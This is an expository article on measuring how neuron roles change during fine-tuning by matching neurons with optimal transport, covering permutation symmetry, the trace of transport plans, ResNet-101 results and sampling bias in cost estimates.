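# Using optimal transport to compare neuron roles before and after fine-tuning, and whether neuron permutation matters

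## Neurons, permutation symmetry and optimal transport

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a new task. For example, a network that sorts photographs into general categories can be fine-tuned to classify aircraft models or bird species, usually with far fewer labelled images than training from scratch would need. The extra training changes the weights, and therefore what individual neurons compute. Optimal transport, a mathematical theory of moving one collection of things onto another at the least total cost, can measure that change by pairing the neurons of the fine-tuned network with those of the original. The pairing shows how many neurons still match their original versions. A symmetry shared by almost all neural networks determines whether this pairing is needed or whether neuron 17 in one network can simply be compared with neuron 17 in the other.

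A neuron here means one unit of a layer, or one channel in a convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across an image). Li, Grandvalet and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport*, treat each neuron as a function that takes the network's input and returns a number, called its activation. The activations of all d neurons in a layer on n inputs form a table with d rows and n columns, which is the layer's representation of those inputs. From here on, a neuron's "role" means its row, the pattern of its activations across the inputs. Two neurons have similar roles when their rows, treated as vectors, are close together. This definition deliberately excludes the weights that produce the activations, because distances between the weights of two deep networks reveal little about how differently the networks behave.

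### Why the order of neurons is arbitrary

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output, y = vᵀ f(Wx). Here x is the input, each row of W holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, f is the activation function, which acts on each neuron's sum separately, and v holds the outgoing weights. Let Π be a permutation matrix, a square table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying a vector by Π reorders its entries, and multiplying by the transpose Πᵀ puts them back, so ΠᵀΠ is the identity matrix. Then

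y = vᵀ f(Wx) = vᵀ ΠᵀΠ f(Wx) = (Πv)ᵀ f(ΠWx).

The second expression follows from the first because ΠᵀΠ is the identity matrix. The last step moves Π inside f. This works because f applies the same function to each neuron's sum, so the result is the same whether the reordering happens before or after f. The expression on the right is a network with different weights, ΠW and Πv, but the same output for every input. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons*, give the same derivation with bias terms included.

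Reordering hidden neurons preserves the network's function if each neuron's outgoing weights move with it. Let f be the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and let the two hidden neurons compute f(x₁ − x₂) and f(x₁ + x₂), with outgoing weights 2 and 1. For the input (2, 1), the activations are 1 and 3, and the output is 2·1 + 1·3 = 5. Swapping the neurons together with their outgoing weights gives 1·3 + 2·1, which is still 5. Swapping only the incoming weights gives 2·3 + 1·1 = 7, so the network computes a different function.

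In a deeper network, each hidden layer can have its own permutation, and the weight matrix of layer l becomes Π_l W_l Π_{l−1}ᵀ. Only the input and output layers stay fixed, because each pixel and class label has a specific meaning. In convolutional layers, the permutation reorders whole channels. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) puts the number of equivalent networks at no less than the product of the factorials of the hidden layers' widths. A single layer of 96 channels has 96!, or about 10¹⁵⁰, possible orderings.

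Neural networks have other symmetries besides permutation, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) show in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) treats this rescaling alongside permutation. A permutation only reorders the rows of the activation table, while a rescaling multiplies one row by a constant, so a plain distance between rows would count a rescaled neuron as changed. Without the nonlinearity f, any invertible matrix could replace Π, and a layer could mix its neurons freely without changing the output. The nonlinearity is therefore a large part of why it makes sense to talk about the role of a single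 neuron.

### Separate starts and shared starts

When two networks are trained independently, neurons with the same index are no more likely to have similar roles than neurons with different indices. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) attributes this to symmetry in the architecture and initialization. All neurons in a layer have initial weights drawn from the same distribution, so no position in the layer differs in advance from any other. Two networks might therefore learn exactly the same features but store them in different orders. *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (Singh and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which neuron p of one network may behave quite unlike neuron p of the other but closely resemble the other's neuron p + 1.

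Fine-tuning is different because one network starts from the other's weights. Before the first training step, neuron i is the same in both networks, and training then changes the weights in small steps. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, reports that networks fine-tuned from a common base are much easier to average than networks trained from different starting points, and attributes this partly to pre-training having already fixed the configuration of the neurons. If that is right, a neuron's index remains a good label for it after fine-tuning.

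Permutation symmetry guarantees that a network would work equally well with neurons i and j exchanged, but not that training ever exchanges them. Training need not follow a straight line from the network's weights to those of its swapped copy, but that route would be awkward, because halfway along it the two neurons have identical weights and the layer has in effect lost a neuron.

Li, Xu and colleagues argue that neurons can drift out of position during training even when every copy of a model starts from the same weights. They study federated learning, in which each round a server sends one model to many participants, each participant trains it on private data, and the server averages the resulting weights index by index. They argue that neurons drift more when the participants' data differ more. To prevent this, they add a fixed, position-dependent value to each neuron's output, or multiply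 the output by such a value, which breaks the permutation symmetry and ties neurons to their places. If they are right, starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee that neurons stay aligned, and drift would be a particular concern when fine-tuning on a very different task.

Some methods assume that each neuron keeps its role during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning penalty L2-SP penalizes the squared distance between a network's weights and their pre-trained values, and Li, Grandvalet and colleagues point out that this makes the assumption implicitly. Identity matching makes it explicitly by pairing each neuron with the neuron at the same index in the other network. If the assumption is wrong, an index-by-index comparison can show a large change in a layer whose neurons have only switched positions.

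### Optimal transport between two layers

In 1781, Gaspard Monge studied how to move excavated soil to where it should go with the least total effort. *On sparsity, extremal structure, and monotonicity properties* (Vayer, 2026) sets out the modern discrete form of this problem, which uses two sets of points with masses attached and equal total mass in each set. A cost matrix M gives the cost Mᵢⱼ of moving one unit of mass from point i of the first set to point j of the second. A transport plan P gives the mass Pᵢⱼ moved from i to j. Its entries cannot be negative, row i must sum to the mass available at point i, and column j must sum to the mass required at point j. Among the plans that satisfy these conditions, an optimal one minimises the total cost, the sum of PᵢⱼMᵢⱼ over all i and j.

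For two layers of d neurons each, the points are the neurons, every neuron has mass 1/d, and Mᵢⱼ is the distance between the activations of neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other. The mass is a bookkeeping weight here and has nothing to do with probability. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with these invented distances:

| | Original neuron 1 | Original neuron 2 | Original neuron 3 |
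|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned neuron 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Fine-tuned neuron 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned neuron 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The identity matching has a transport cost of (1 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3. Matching neuron 1 to itself and swapping neurons 2 and 3 lowers this to (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.67, and the four remaining one-to-one matchings are all above 3. The optimal plan is therefore a permutation matrix divided by 3, with 1/3 in three cells and zeros elsewhere.

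A transport plan can split a neuron's mass among several partners, but when both layers have d neurons of mass 1/d, at least one optimal plan does no splitting. This standard result rests on a theorem of Birkhoff and appears in Peyré and Cuturi's textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018). To see why it holds, suppose an optimal plan splits the mass of some neuron. That neuron's row then has at least two entries strictly between 0 and 1/d. The columns of those entries must also add up to 1/d, so each contains another split entry. Because the table is finite, moving from one split entry to the next, alternately along rows and columns, eventually closes a loop. Adding a small amount to every second entry of the loop and subtracting it from the others leaves all row and column sums unchanged. The total cost changes in proportion to the amount, and since the plan was already optimal, neither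 this shift nor its reverse can lower the cost, so the change must be zero. The shift can therefore be increased until some entry reaches zero. The new plan has the same cost and fewer nonzero entries, and repeating the procedure removes all the splits.

The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal plan has this form, but Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, notes that split plans can also be optimal when there are ties. Changing the bottom-right 5 in the table to a 1 makes the identity matching cost 5/3, the same as the crossed matching. Any mixture of the two is also optimal, including the one that puts 1/6 in each of the four cells shared by neurons 2 and 3. Fine-tuned neuron 2 is still closer to original neuron 3 than to original neuron 2, yet matching it to original neuron 2 is now part of an optimal solution. This is possible because optimal transport minimises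 the total cost over the layer, so a single neuron may not be matched to its nearest counterpart.

Most uses of optimal transport in machine learning move examples rather than neurons. In domain adaptation, one of Peyré's illustrations, the plan carries labels from labelled source samples to unlabelled target samples. Each point is then one input, or one column in the table of activations. Neuron transport instead treats each row as a point, so the number of neurons sets the number of points, and the number of inputs sets how many coordinates each point has. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues stress this reversal because it is easy to miss.

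### Earlier work on matching neurons

One-to-one matching of neurons by their activations goes back at least to *Convergent Learning*. Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier modelled on AlexNet, a convolutional network, each from a different random initialisation. The copies reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers recorded activations over the whole validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and correlated every neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another. Correlation ignores the scale of activations, so a neuron that was merely rescaled would still count as a match. They then paired neurons in two ways. The first gave each neuron its best-correlated partner, even if several neurons shared it. The second used each partner only once and maximised the sum of the correlations,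 which is the equal-mass transport problem with similarity in place of cost.

Many neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart in the other network, but others did not. In the first layer, correlations with even the freely chosen partners ranged from near 1 down to about 0.3. The two procedures agreed for most neurons, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. The suggested explanation is that the networks devote different numbers of neurons to the same job. If one network has six filters for human faces and another has five, the sixth filter gets an almost unrelated partner, because one-to-one matching pairs every neuron whether or not a good match exists.

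Singh and Jaggi used this matching to merge two trained networks into one by averaging their weights. Plain averaging usually fails because it combines unrelated neurons. Layer by layer, they gave each neuron in a layer equal mass, measured the distance between neurons by either activations or incoming weights, and solved the transport problem. They then used the transport plan to rearrange the first network's weights to fit the second before averaging. On standard image classifiers, this clearly outperformed plain averaging, even when activation-based matching used as few as 25 input samples. This is good evidence that the matched neurons have similar roles, though it comes from networks in which neurons with the same index had little reason to correspond. Optimal transport also works for layers of different widths, where no permutation exists and some neurons must split their mass.

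The benefit of matching neurons is harder to show for fine-tuning, because matching each neuron to itself is correct when fine-tuning begins. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues used optimal transport to compare each layer of a network before and after fine-tuning, and estimated how many neurons had kept their roles from the diagonal of the transport plan.

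## Measuring role change with the trace of a transport plan

For a layer of 2,048 neurons, the transport plan is a table with more than four million entries. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues reduce it to a single number, the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. Those entries hold the mass that stays at the same index, so the trace gives the share of neurons that the plan matches to their own earlier versions. In the main analysis, the researchers calculate the plan after fine-tuning and do not use it in training.

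### Computing the trace

The calculation needs the pre-trained network, the fine-tuned network and n inputs that both networks process. For a given layer, let A_i be the row of activations of neuron i after fine-tuning, and let T_j be the row of neuron j in the pre-trained network. The cost matrix holds the Euclidean distances between these rows:

M_ij = ‖A_i − T_j‖₂ = √( Σ_k (A_ik − T_jk)² )

The sum runs over the inputs k. Both networks must receive the same inputs in the same order, because otherwise the subtraction would compare responses to different images. Distances grow as n grows, but multiplying every distance by the same constant does not change which plan is optimal.

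A channel in a convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers for each image, one for each position. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020), which matches neurons between two networks of the same architecture, keeps all of these numbers, so a channel with k positions has a row of n·k numbers for n images. According to the paper, the comparison can use a neuron's values from before or after the activation function.

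Consider a layer of three neurons and three inputs, with these activations:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 3, 2) |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 3, 1) | (4, 1, 1) |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 1, 5) | (1, 1, 4) |

The distance between fine-tuned neuron 1 and original neuron 1 is √(4² + 3² + 1²) = √26, or about 5.10. The other eight distances follow in the same way:

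| | Original neuron 1 | Original neuron 2 | Original neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned neuron 1 | 5.10 | 1.00 | 3.74 |
| Fine-tuned neuron 2 | 1.00 | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Fine-tuned neuron 3 | 4.36 | 3.74 | 1.00 |

Identity matching has a mean cost of (5.10 + 4.47 + 1.00)/3 = 3.52. The best plan swaps neurons 1 and 2, keeps neuron 3 in place and has a mean cost of 1.00. The next-best one-to-one matching has a mean cost of 2.83, so there is little doubt about which matching is best. The best plan puts mass 1/3 in each of three cells, and only the cell for neuron 3 is on the diagonal, so the trace is 1/3.

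Every fine-tuned neuron differs from its partner by 1 on a single input, so most of the cost of identity matching comes from neurons 1 and 2 swapping roles.

The transport cost doesn't depend on how either network's neurons are ordered, but the trace does. A random reordering leaves one neuron in its original position on average, whatever the size of the layer, so for 2,048 neurons the trace would be about 0.0005. The trace would be about that low for two independently trained networks even if their features were identical, so it is informative only when both networks' neuron numbering comes from the same starting point.

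The trace also doesn't measure how far a neuron has moved or where it went. A neuron whose activations have changed a lot still contributes its full mass to the trace if the plan matches it to the same neuron from before fine-tuning. When the trace is zero, the neurons could have swapped in pairs or all shifted along one long cycle, and only the full plan can distinguish the two.

With one plan per layer, a neuron can be matched only to neurons in the same layer of the other network. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) removes this restriction by calculating neuron-level transport between different pairs of layers, then using a second plan to match the layers. There is less reason to doubt which layers correspond after fine-tuning, but a layer-by-layer trace could not detect that a role had moved up or down a layer.

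### Solving for the plan

Finding the best plan is a linear program, and solving it exactly takes on the order of d³ log d steps for d neurons. The usual faster method is the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds a term, weighted by ε, to the transport cost to favour spreading mass over many cells. It starts from a table with entries exp(−M_ij/ε) and rescales the rows and columns in turn until they have the required sums. Every entry of the resulting plan is positive, so the plan never matches neurons strictly one to one. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues avoided the algorithm because this smoothing could obscure permutations.

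An idealised case shows how badly smoothing can distort a trace. Suppose the two networks are identical, so that each neuron is at distance 0 from itself, and any two different neurons are at distance 1. The correct trace is 1. With ε = 1, the Sinkhorn plan has a trace of 1/(1 + (d − 1)e⁻¹), which is 0.73 for two neurons and 0.001 for 2,048. Anyone who read 0.001 as the share of neurons that kept their roles would conclude that almost all had changed, when none had. A smaller ε reduces the error, but Xie, Wang and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Fast Proximal Point Method for Computing Exact Wasserstein Distance* that the entries exp(−M_ij/ε) can then become too small for a computer to represent, and the number of rescaling steps rises drastically.

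Their alternative, called IPOT, keeps a moderate amount of smoothing but applies it repeatedly. In each round, it multiplies the table exp(−M_ij/β), where β has the same role as ε, entry by entry with the plan from the previous round. It then rescales the rows and columns, usually just once. Cells with a large M_ij shrink with every round, so the plan approaches an exact solution. In the idealised case with β = 1, the trace after t rounds is 1/(1 + (d − 1)e⁻ᵗ). For 2,048 neurons, that is 0.91 after ten rounds and above 0.9999 after twenty.

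Xie and colleagues prove that IPOT converges to an exact solution under certain conditions, but say these are hard to verify in practice. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues chose IPOT and found it 1.6 times as fast as solving the linear program directly. They acknowledge that an iterative method is not guaranteed to reach the exact plan. Stopping too early would leave some mass off the diagonal, so a layer that had barely changed would get too low a trace.

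### When the trace equals one

Li, Grandvalet and colleagues explain that the trace is one if every fine-tuned neuron remains closer to its own earlier activations than to those of any other neuron. The smallest entry in each row of M then lies on the diagonal, so no plan can have a lower transport cost than the one that keeps all the mass there.

The condition isn't necessary, however. If the cost matrix has rows (1, 0.9) and (5, 1), fine-tuned neuron 1 is closer to original neuron 2 than to its own earlier self. But identity matching has a mean cost of 1, while swapping the matches has a mean cost of (0.9 + 5)/2 = 2.95, so the best plan is still the identity and the trace is one.

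Those four numbers illustrate the logic, but they cannot all be Euclidean distances. By the triangle inequality, the 5 could be at most 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9. Replacing it with 2.9 gives distances that real activations can produce. For example, suppose that on a single input the original neurons output 0 and 1.9 and the fine-tuned ones output 1 and 2.9. The rows of M are then (1, 0.9) and (2.9, 1), so the average distance is 1 under identity matching and 1.9 under the crossed matching. Both outputs rose by 1, which put fine-tuned neuron 1 slightly closer to original neuron 2 than to original neuron 1. But the crossed matching would also pair fine-tuned neuron 2 with original neuron 1, which is 2.9 away.

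Apart from ties, the trace is one exactly when no group of neurons could reduce its total distance by swapping original partners within the group. For a pair i and j, this means M_ii + M_jj is smaller than M_ij + M_ji.

The trace can therefore differ from the share of neurons that remain nearest to their former selves. In the last example, the trace is 1, but only one of the two neurons is still nearest to itself. The trace can also be lower than this share, when the plan assigns a neuron's original partner to another neuron. The share is the fraction of rows of M whose smallest entry is on the diagonal, so computing it doesn't require solving a transport problem.

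### Traces by layer in ResNet-101

Li, Grandvalet and colleagues applied the measure to ResNet-101, a convolutional image classifier with an initial convolutional layer followed by 33 residual units of three layers each. They started from weights trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned the network separately on five tasks, Aircraft100, Birds200, Cars196, Dogs120 and Foods101, where the number in each name is the number of classes. For each task, they replaced the final classification layer with a new, randomly initialized one. They trained for 9,000 iterations on batches of 64 images, except on Foods101, where they trained for 16,000 iterations.

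All five runs used the L2-SP penalty, (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖², where w⁰ holds the pre-trained weights and α sets the penalty's strength. The new classification layer has no pre-trained weights, so the penalty covers only the inherited layers. The penalty makes it harder for two neurons to exchange roles, because it pulls all their weights back toward their pre-trained values. After fine-tuning, the researchers ran 3,000 validation examples through both versions of the network and computed one transport plan per layer.

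The trace tended to stay level or fall with depth. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues expected this, since a neuron is more likely to change its role if the neurons that feed into it have changed theirs. But the trace could also rise with depth because of permutation symmetry. Two neurons could swap places along with their outgoing weights without affecting the next layer, and that layer's trace could then return to one. A trace that doesn't recover with depth fits better with changes that accumulate from layer to layer than with such swaps.

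The design of ResNet-101 also limits where neurons can swap freely. Each residual unit adds its output to its input, channel by channel. Swapping two channels of that sum preserves the network's function only if the same two channels are swapped in every unit that reads from the sum or adds to it. The channels of the first two layers inside a unit don't have this restriction.

The five tasks gave quite different results. On Dogs120, neurons kept their roles throughout the network, so the trace stayed at about one. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues explain that the dog breeds are already ImageNet classes and the Dogs120 training images are part of ImageNet. Fine-tuning on them therefore repeats part of the network's original task. Birds200 also overlaps with ImageNet but draws finer distinctions between species, and its representation changed slightly. On Foods101, Cars196 and Aircraft100, the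 plans departed somewhat from the identity throughout the network.

Foods101 had a longer training schedule than the others, which might have contributed to its lower trace. But training length cannot explain the contrast between Dogs120 and Cars196 or Aircraft100, because those three had the same number of iterations. The researchers chose α and the learning rate by cross-validation, so differences in these settings could also confound comparisons between tasks. A weaker penalty or a higher learning rate would let neurons change more on a task, regardless of its images.

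Some of the same researchers had earlier reached a more reassuring conclusion about L2-SP, that neurons largely retained their roles. In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) compared each neuron only with itself, using R², the share of the variation in a neuron's fine-tuned activations that its original activations account for. On the Stanford Dogs dataset, R² was very close to 1 in the first layers of ResNet-101 and still around 0.6 at the greatest depth. They noted that this comparison makes sense only if few roles have switched between neurons. Dogs was the only one of the five tasks in the later transport analysis for which that assumption held throughout the network.

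The two results for dogs also show that the trace can be one even when neurons' responses have changed. An R² of 0.6 means that a deep neuron's responses have changed noticeably but still resemble its earlier responses closely enough for the transport plan to pair the two. With ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero instead of towards their pre-trained values, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine saw important changes even in the first layers, and R² eventually fell to quite low values. The traces measured with L2-SP therefore probably overstate how well neurons keep their roles during ordinary fine-tuning.

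Accuracy on the original task is a check that does not require matching neurons. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2020), in *A baseline regularization scheme for transfer learning with convolutional neural networks*, put the original classification layer back on fine-tuned networks and tested them on ImageNet, where the pre-trained network had scored 76.7%. With L2-SP, ImageNet accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points after fine-tuning on dogs and by 64.5 points after fine-tuning on foods. With ordinary weight decay, the drop for foods was only slightly larger, at 68.6 points, so L2-SP evidently did not keep that network close to its starting point. The traces rank the two tasks in the same order.

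The drop in ImageNet accuracy doesn't establish that neurons exchanged roles. The original classification layer depends on the order of the neurons below it, so reordering them would ruin accuracy as thoroughly as losing their features. The size of the drop on foods does confirm that the low trace reflects a large change in the network and isn't just an artefact of the transport calculation.

Li, Grandvalet and colleagues conclude from the traces that neurons may exchange roles during fine-tuning, "possibly in large proportions", whereas L2-SP assumes that roles stay fixed. They think the same is likely for other penalties that use the pre-trained weights as their reference. The traces show that this assumption can fail, but "exchange" is an interpretation, since a low trace can have causes other than swapped roles.

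### Traces during fine-tuning

The second measurement tracked the trace during training, in runs that replaced L2-SP with a penalty on the transport cost itself. At each iteration, the researchers computed the cost matrix M from the current batch of 64 images, solved for the plan P and added α Σ P_ij M_ij to the loss. They applied the penalty to the penultimate layer and to the output of the 19th residual unit, a little past the middle of the network. These calculations also produced the traces.

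This transport penalty improved accuracy over L2-SP on four of the five tasks. It does not use a neuron's index, so a neuron can take over another's role without increasing the penalty, provided that some other neuron fills the role it left. L2-SP would penalize the same exchange.

The two networks start identical in the inherited layers, so the trace begins at one unless there are ties. In the penultimate layer, it fell suddenly at the start of fine-tuning. The transport plan for Dogs120 again stayed close to the identity, and the tasks ended in roughly the same order as with L2-SP, but with lower traces. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues attribute the lower values to the greater freedom the transport penalty allows. The two sets of traces are not entirely comparable, because the L2-SP traces came from 3,000 examples and these came from 64 at a time.

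They describe the early drop as the most striking feature of the curves but do not explain it. The new classification layer is a plausible cause. Its weights are random at first, so the earliest updates push the neurons below it in directions that have little to do with their previous roles. The learning rate is also highest in this phase and does not fall until thousands of iterations later.

Unlike the post hoc analysis, this measurement influences the training it tracks. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues hold the plan fixed when they calculate the gradient of the penalty, so each update pulls a neuron towards the original neuron the plan currently assigns to it. An early mismatch could therefore reinforce itself. But each iteration uses a new plan based on new images, so chance mismatches could cancel out.

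The curves changed fairly smoothly during training, which Li, Grandvalet and colleagues take as evidence that traces from small batches are stable enough to use. Smooth curves do rule out large random jumps between batches, but estimates that were consistently too low would also produce smooth curves.

At the 19th residual unit, the trace also dropped suddenly at the start, but it levelled off much sooner and generally at a higher value. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues had expected neuron roles to be better preserved there, because earlier layers compute generic features that a new task can reuse, while later layers are more specific to the original task. The new classification layer could also explain the difference if it caused the initial disruption, since 14 residual units lie between that layer and the 19th unit.

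## Estimating the cost matrix

The cost matrix behind a trace is always an estimate, because it compares neurons on a limited sample of inputs. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues define the ideal distance between two neurons a and b by

‖a − b‖² = E[(a(x) − b(x))²],

the expected squared difference between their outputs when x comes from the distribution of inputs. Nobody can compute this expectation for real photographs, so an average over n sampled inputs takes its place:

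(1/n) Σ_k (a(x_k) − b(x_k))².

Multiplying the square root of this average by √n gives the Euclidean cost M_ij used for the traces. The constant √n does not affect the optimal plan, but taking the square root can change it.

### Euclidean, squared and correlation costs

Suppose that, on a single input, three neurons output 2, 3 and 4 before fine-tuning and 3, 4 and 5 afterwards. Each activation has risen by 1. A cyclic shift, which matches fine-tuned neurons 1, 2 and 3 to original neurons 2, 3 and 1, makes two perfect matches and one poor one:

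| Matching | Total Euclidean cost | Total squared cost | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| Cyclic shift | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 |

With the Euclidean cost, the two matchings tie, so the trace could be 1 or 0 depending on which solution the solver returns. With the squared cost, the identity matching is clearly better.

Adding a second input can break the tie so that the two costs give different optimal matchings. Suppose all three neurons output 0 on it before fine-tuning, and 0, 0 and 1 afterwards. The total Euclidean cost is 1 + 1 + √2 (about 3.41) for the identity matching and √10 (about 3.16) for the cyclic shift, which is the lowest of all six matchings. The total squared cost is 4 for the identity and 10 for the shift. The same activations therefore give a trace of 0 with the Euclidean cost and 1 with the squared cost.

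The squared cost has a useful property here. Expanding it gives

‖A_i − T_j‖² = ‖A_i‖² + ‖T_j‖² − 2 A_i·T_j.

A one-to-one matching uses every neuron exactly once, so the squared lengths of A_i and T_j in the squared Euclidean cost add up to the same total for every matching, and only the products A_i·T_j affect which matching is best. If fine-tuning adds the same row of numbers to every neuron, the total of these products changes by the same amount for every matching, so the plan stays the same. Such a shift can change the plan under the unsquared Euclidean cost, which Li, Grandvalet and colleagues used. Some of the off-diagonal mass in their plans could therefore come from a general rise or fall in activations, although their results don't show whether it did.

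*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) uses the squared cost and shows how it relates to correlation. If we subtract the mean from each neuron's row and then scale the row to length 1, the squared distance between two rows is 2 − 2r, where r is their correlation. The plan with the lowest squared cost therefore also has the highest total correlation.

Correlation ignores each neuron's own offset and positive scale, whereas the squared cost ignores only an offset common to the layer. Ignoring a neuron's own offset and scale can be reasonable, since adjusting the next layer's weights and biases can undo changes in them. But if a neuron's output shrinks to a hundredth of its former size, its correlation with the original output is still 1, even if the neuron now has almost no influence on the next layer.

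Neurons that output zero on every sampled input cause problems for all three costs. Their correlation with any other neuron is undefined because their variance is zero. With the Euclidean cost, a neuron that became inactive during fine-tuning is closest to whichever original neuron had the weakest activations. With the squared cost, all its products A_i·T_j are zero, so it is matched with whichever original neuron remains after the others are matched.

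Silent neurons also produce ties. If 10 neurons out of 100 are silent in both networks and the other 90 haven't changed, all 10! ways of matching the silent ones cost the same, so an exact solver could return any trace from 0.90 to 1. A method such as IPOT, which starts from a uniform table, would spread the silent neurons' mass evenly among them and give a trace of 0.91.

Singh and Jaggi compared neurons by their values before the activation function, which worked slightly better for merging networks. This also avoids most ties, since two neurons that ReLU sets to zero usually have different negative values beforehand. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, identifies inactive, always-active and identical neurons before matching the rest. The cost there is the Jaccard distance. Of the inputs that activate at least one of the two neurons, it is the fraction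 that activate only one. It ignores how strongly a neuron responds.

### Sampling error

With the squared cost, the gap between two matchings is an average of per-example differences, so its standard error is easy to calculate. Suppose identity matching beats a swap of two neurons by 0.1 per example on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1 across examples. With n independent examples, the estimated gap has a standard error of 1/√n. At n = 64 this is 0.125, more than the gap itself, and the swap wrongly looks better about 21% of the time. At n = 3,000 the standard error is about 0.018, and the swap wrongly looks better in about 2 of every 100 million samples of that size.

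A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs that could swap. Even if every pair had a gap this small, an estimate from 3,000 examples would get only about 0.05 pairs wrong on average. But for a gap of 0.01, the error rate at n = 3,000 is still about 29%. Halving the gap quadruples the number of examples needed for the same reliability, so the choice between nearly identical neurons remains uncertain at any practical sample size.

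Small batches can also miss what a rarely active neuron does. A neuron that responds to one image in 200 has a 73% chance of being inactive throughout a batch of 64 images, but almost no chance of being inactive across 3,000.

Singh and Jaggi measured the effect of sample size when merging two small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Plain averaging of the weights gave 73.8% accuracy. Matching neurons before averaging gave 24.8% with 2 examples, 75.0% with 10, 91.0% with 25, 95.4% with 100 and 95.8% with 200. These figures probably understate how many examples are needed to estimate a trace, because mistaking two nearly identical neurons for each other does little harm to a merged network but removes both of them from the diagonal.

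If every neuron has kept its role, the correct trace is 1, and any error of this kind lowers it. The batch traces for Dogs120 still stayed close to 1 during fine-tuning, so 64 examples are evidently enough when neurons remain clearly distinct.

### Why the minimum cost is too low

The estimated transport cost is also biased downward, because the solver picks the matching with the lowest estimated cost, and that estimate may be low partly because its errors happened to be negative. Suppose two matchings have the same true cost and the estimated gap between them has a standard error of 0.125, as above. The lower estimate is then, on average, 0.05 below the true cost. With 3,000 examples, the bias falls to about 0.007. Real layers have far more matchings to choose from, so it is more likely that one has a low estimate by chance.

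In *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) analyse the same problem for a distance that aligns two representations by the best rotation or reflection instead of the best permutation. With many neurons and few inputs, the alignment overfits the sample and makes the representations look too similar. This bias is largest when the representations are very different. In the worst case, the error shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so halving it takes at least four times as many inputs. They also tested two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, using a very large sample to find the correct answer, and small samples again overstated the similarity.

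Their bounds do not apply directly to neuron transport, because a permutation can only reorder a layer's neurons and so has much less freedom to overfit than a rotation, which can mix them all. The bias is still in the same direction. Pospisil and colleagues offer an estimator with less bias but more variance, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no unbiased estimator exists for the square of their rotation-based distance.

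Similarity measures that don't match individual neurons can be biased too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show this for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity score, and correct the bias from sampling too few inputs and neurons. In fine-tuning, researchers can record every neuron in the layer, so only the sampling of inputs is a concern.

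### Does batch noise act as smoothing?

Li, Grandvalet and colleagues suggest that small batches help because the expected value of the estimated cost matrix "is a smoothed version of the exact matrix". They argue that this smoothing would regularize the transport problem, making the solution less sensitive to small details.

Estimating the cost matrix from a random sample of inputs does not blend neighbouring cells. With the squared cost averaged over inputs, the expected estimate equals the exact matrix. With the Euclidean cost, which is the square root of that average, the estimate is biased, but the bias in each cell depends only on that pair of neurons. For example, if the squared difference between two neurons is 0 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half, the exact distance is √2, or about 1.41. Estimates from single inputs are 0 or 2, with an average of 1. This average is too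 low because the difference between the two neurons varies across inputs.

The noise does smooth the plan averaged over batches. In the earlier example with 64 examples per batch, about 79% of batches would match each of the two neurons to itself and 21% would swap them, so the average plan splits each neuron's mass between two partners. *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (2020) studies this effect in general. A single optimal solution can jump when the costs change slightly, but the average solution under suitable random noise changes smoothly.

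Related work on transport between examples is consistent with this. Fatras, Zine and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein*, argue that averaging transport over small batches is an implicit form of regularization. *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* (2021) reports that smaller batches leave fewer zeros in the averaged plan. In both papers, each batch contains only some of the points to be matched, whereas in neuron transport every batch contains all the neurons and only the inputs that determine their costs vary.

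The smoothing affects how the training curves should be read. The trace is a sum of cells of the plan, so the average of many batch traces equals the trace of the average plan. In the example, that average is 0.79, although the correct trace for the two neurons is 1. Averaging over more batches makes the curve steadier but doesn't bring it closer to 1, which only larger batches would do.

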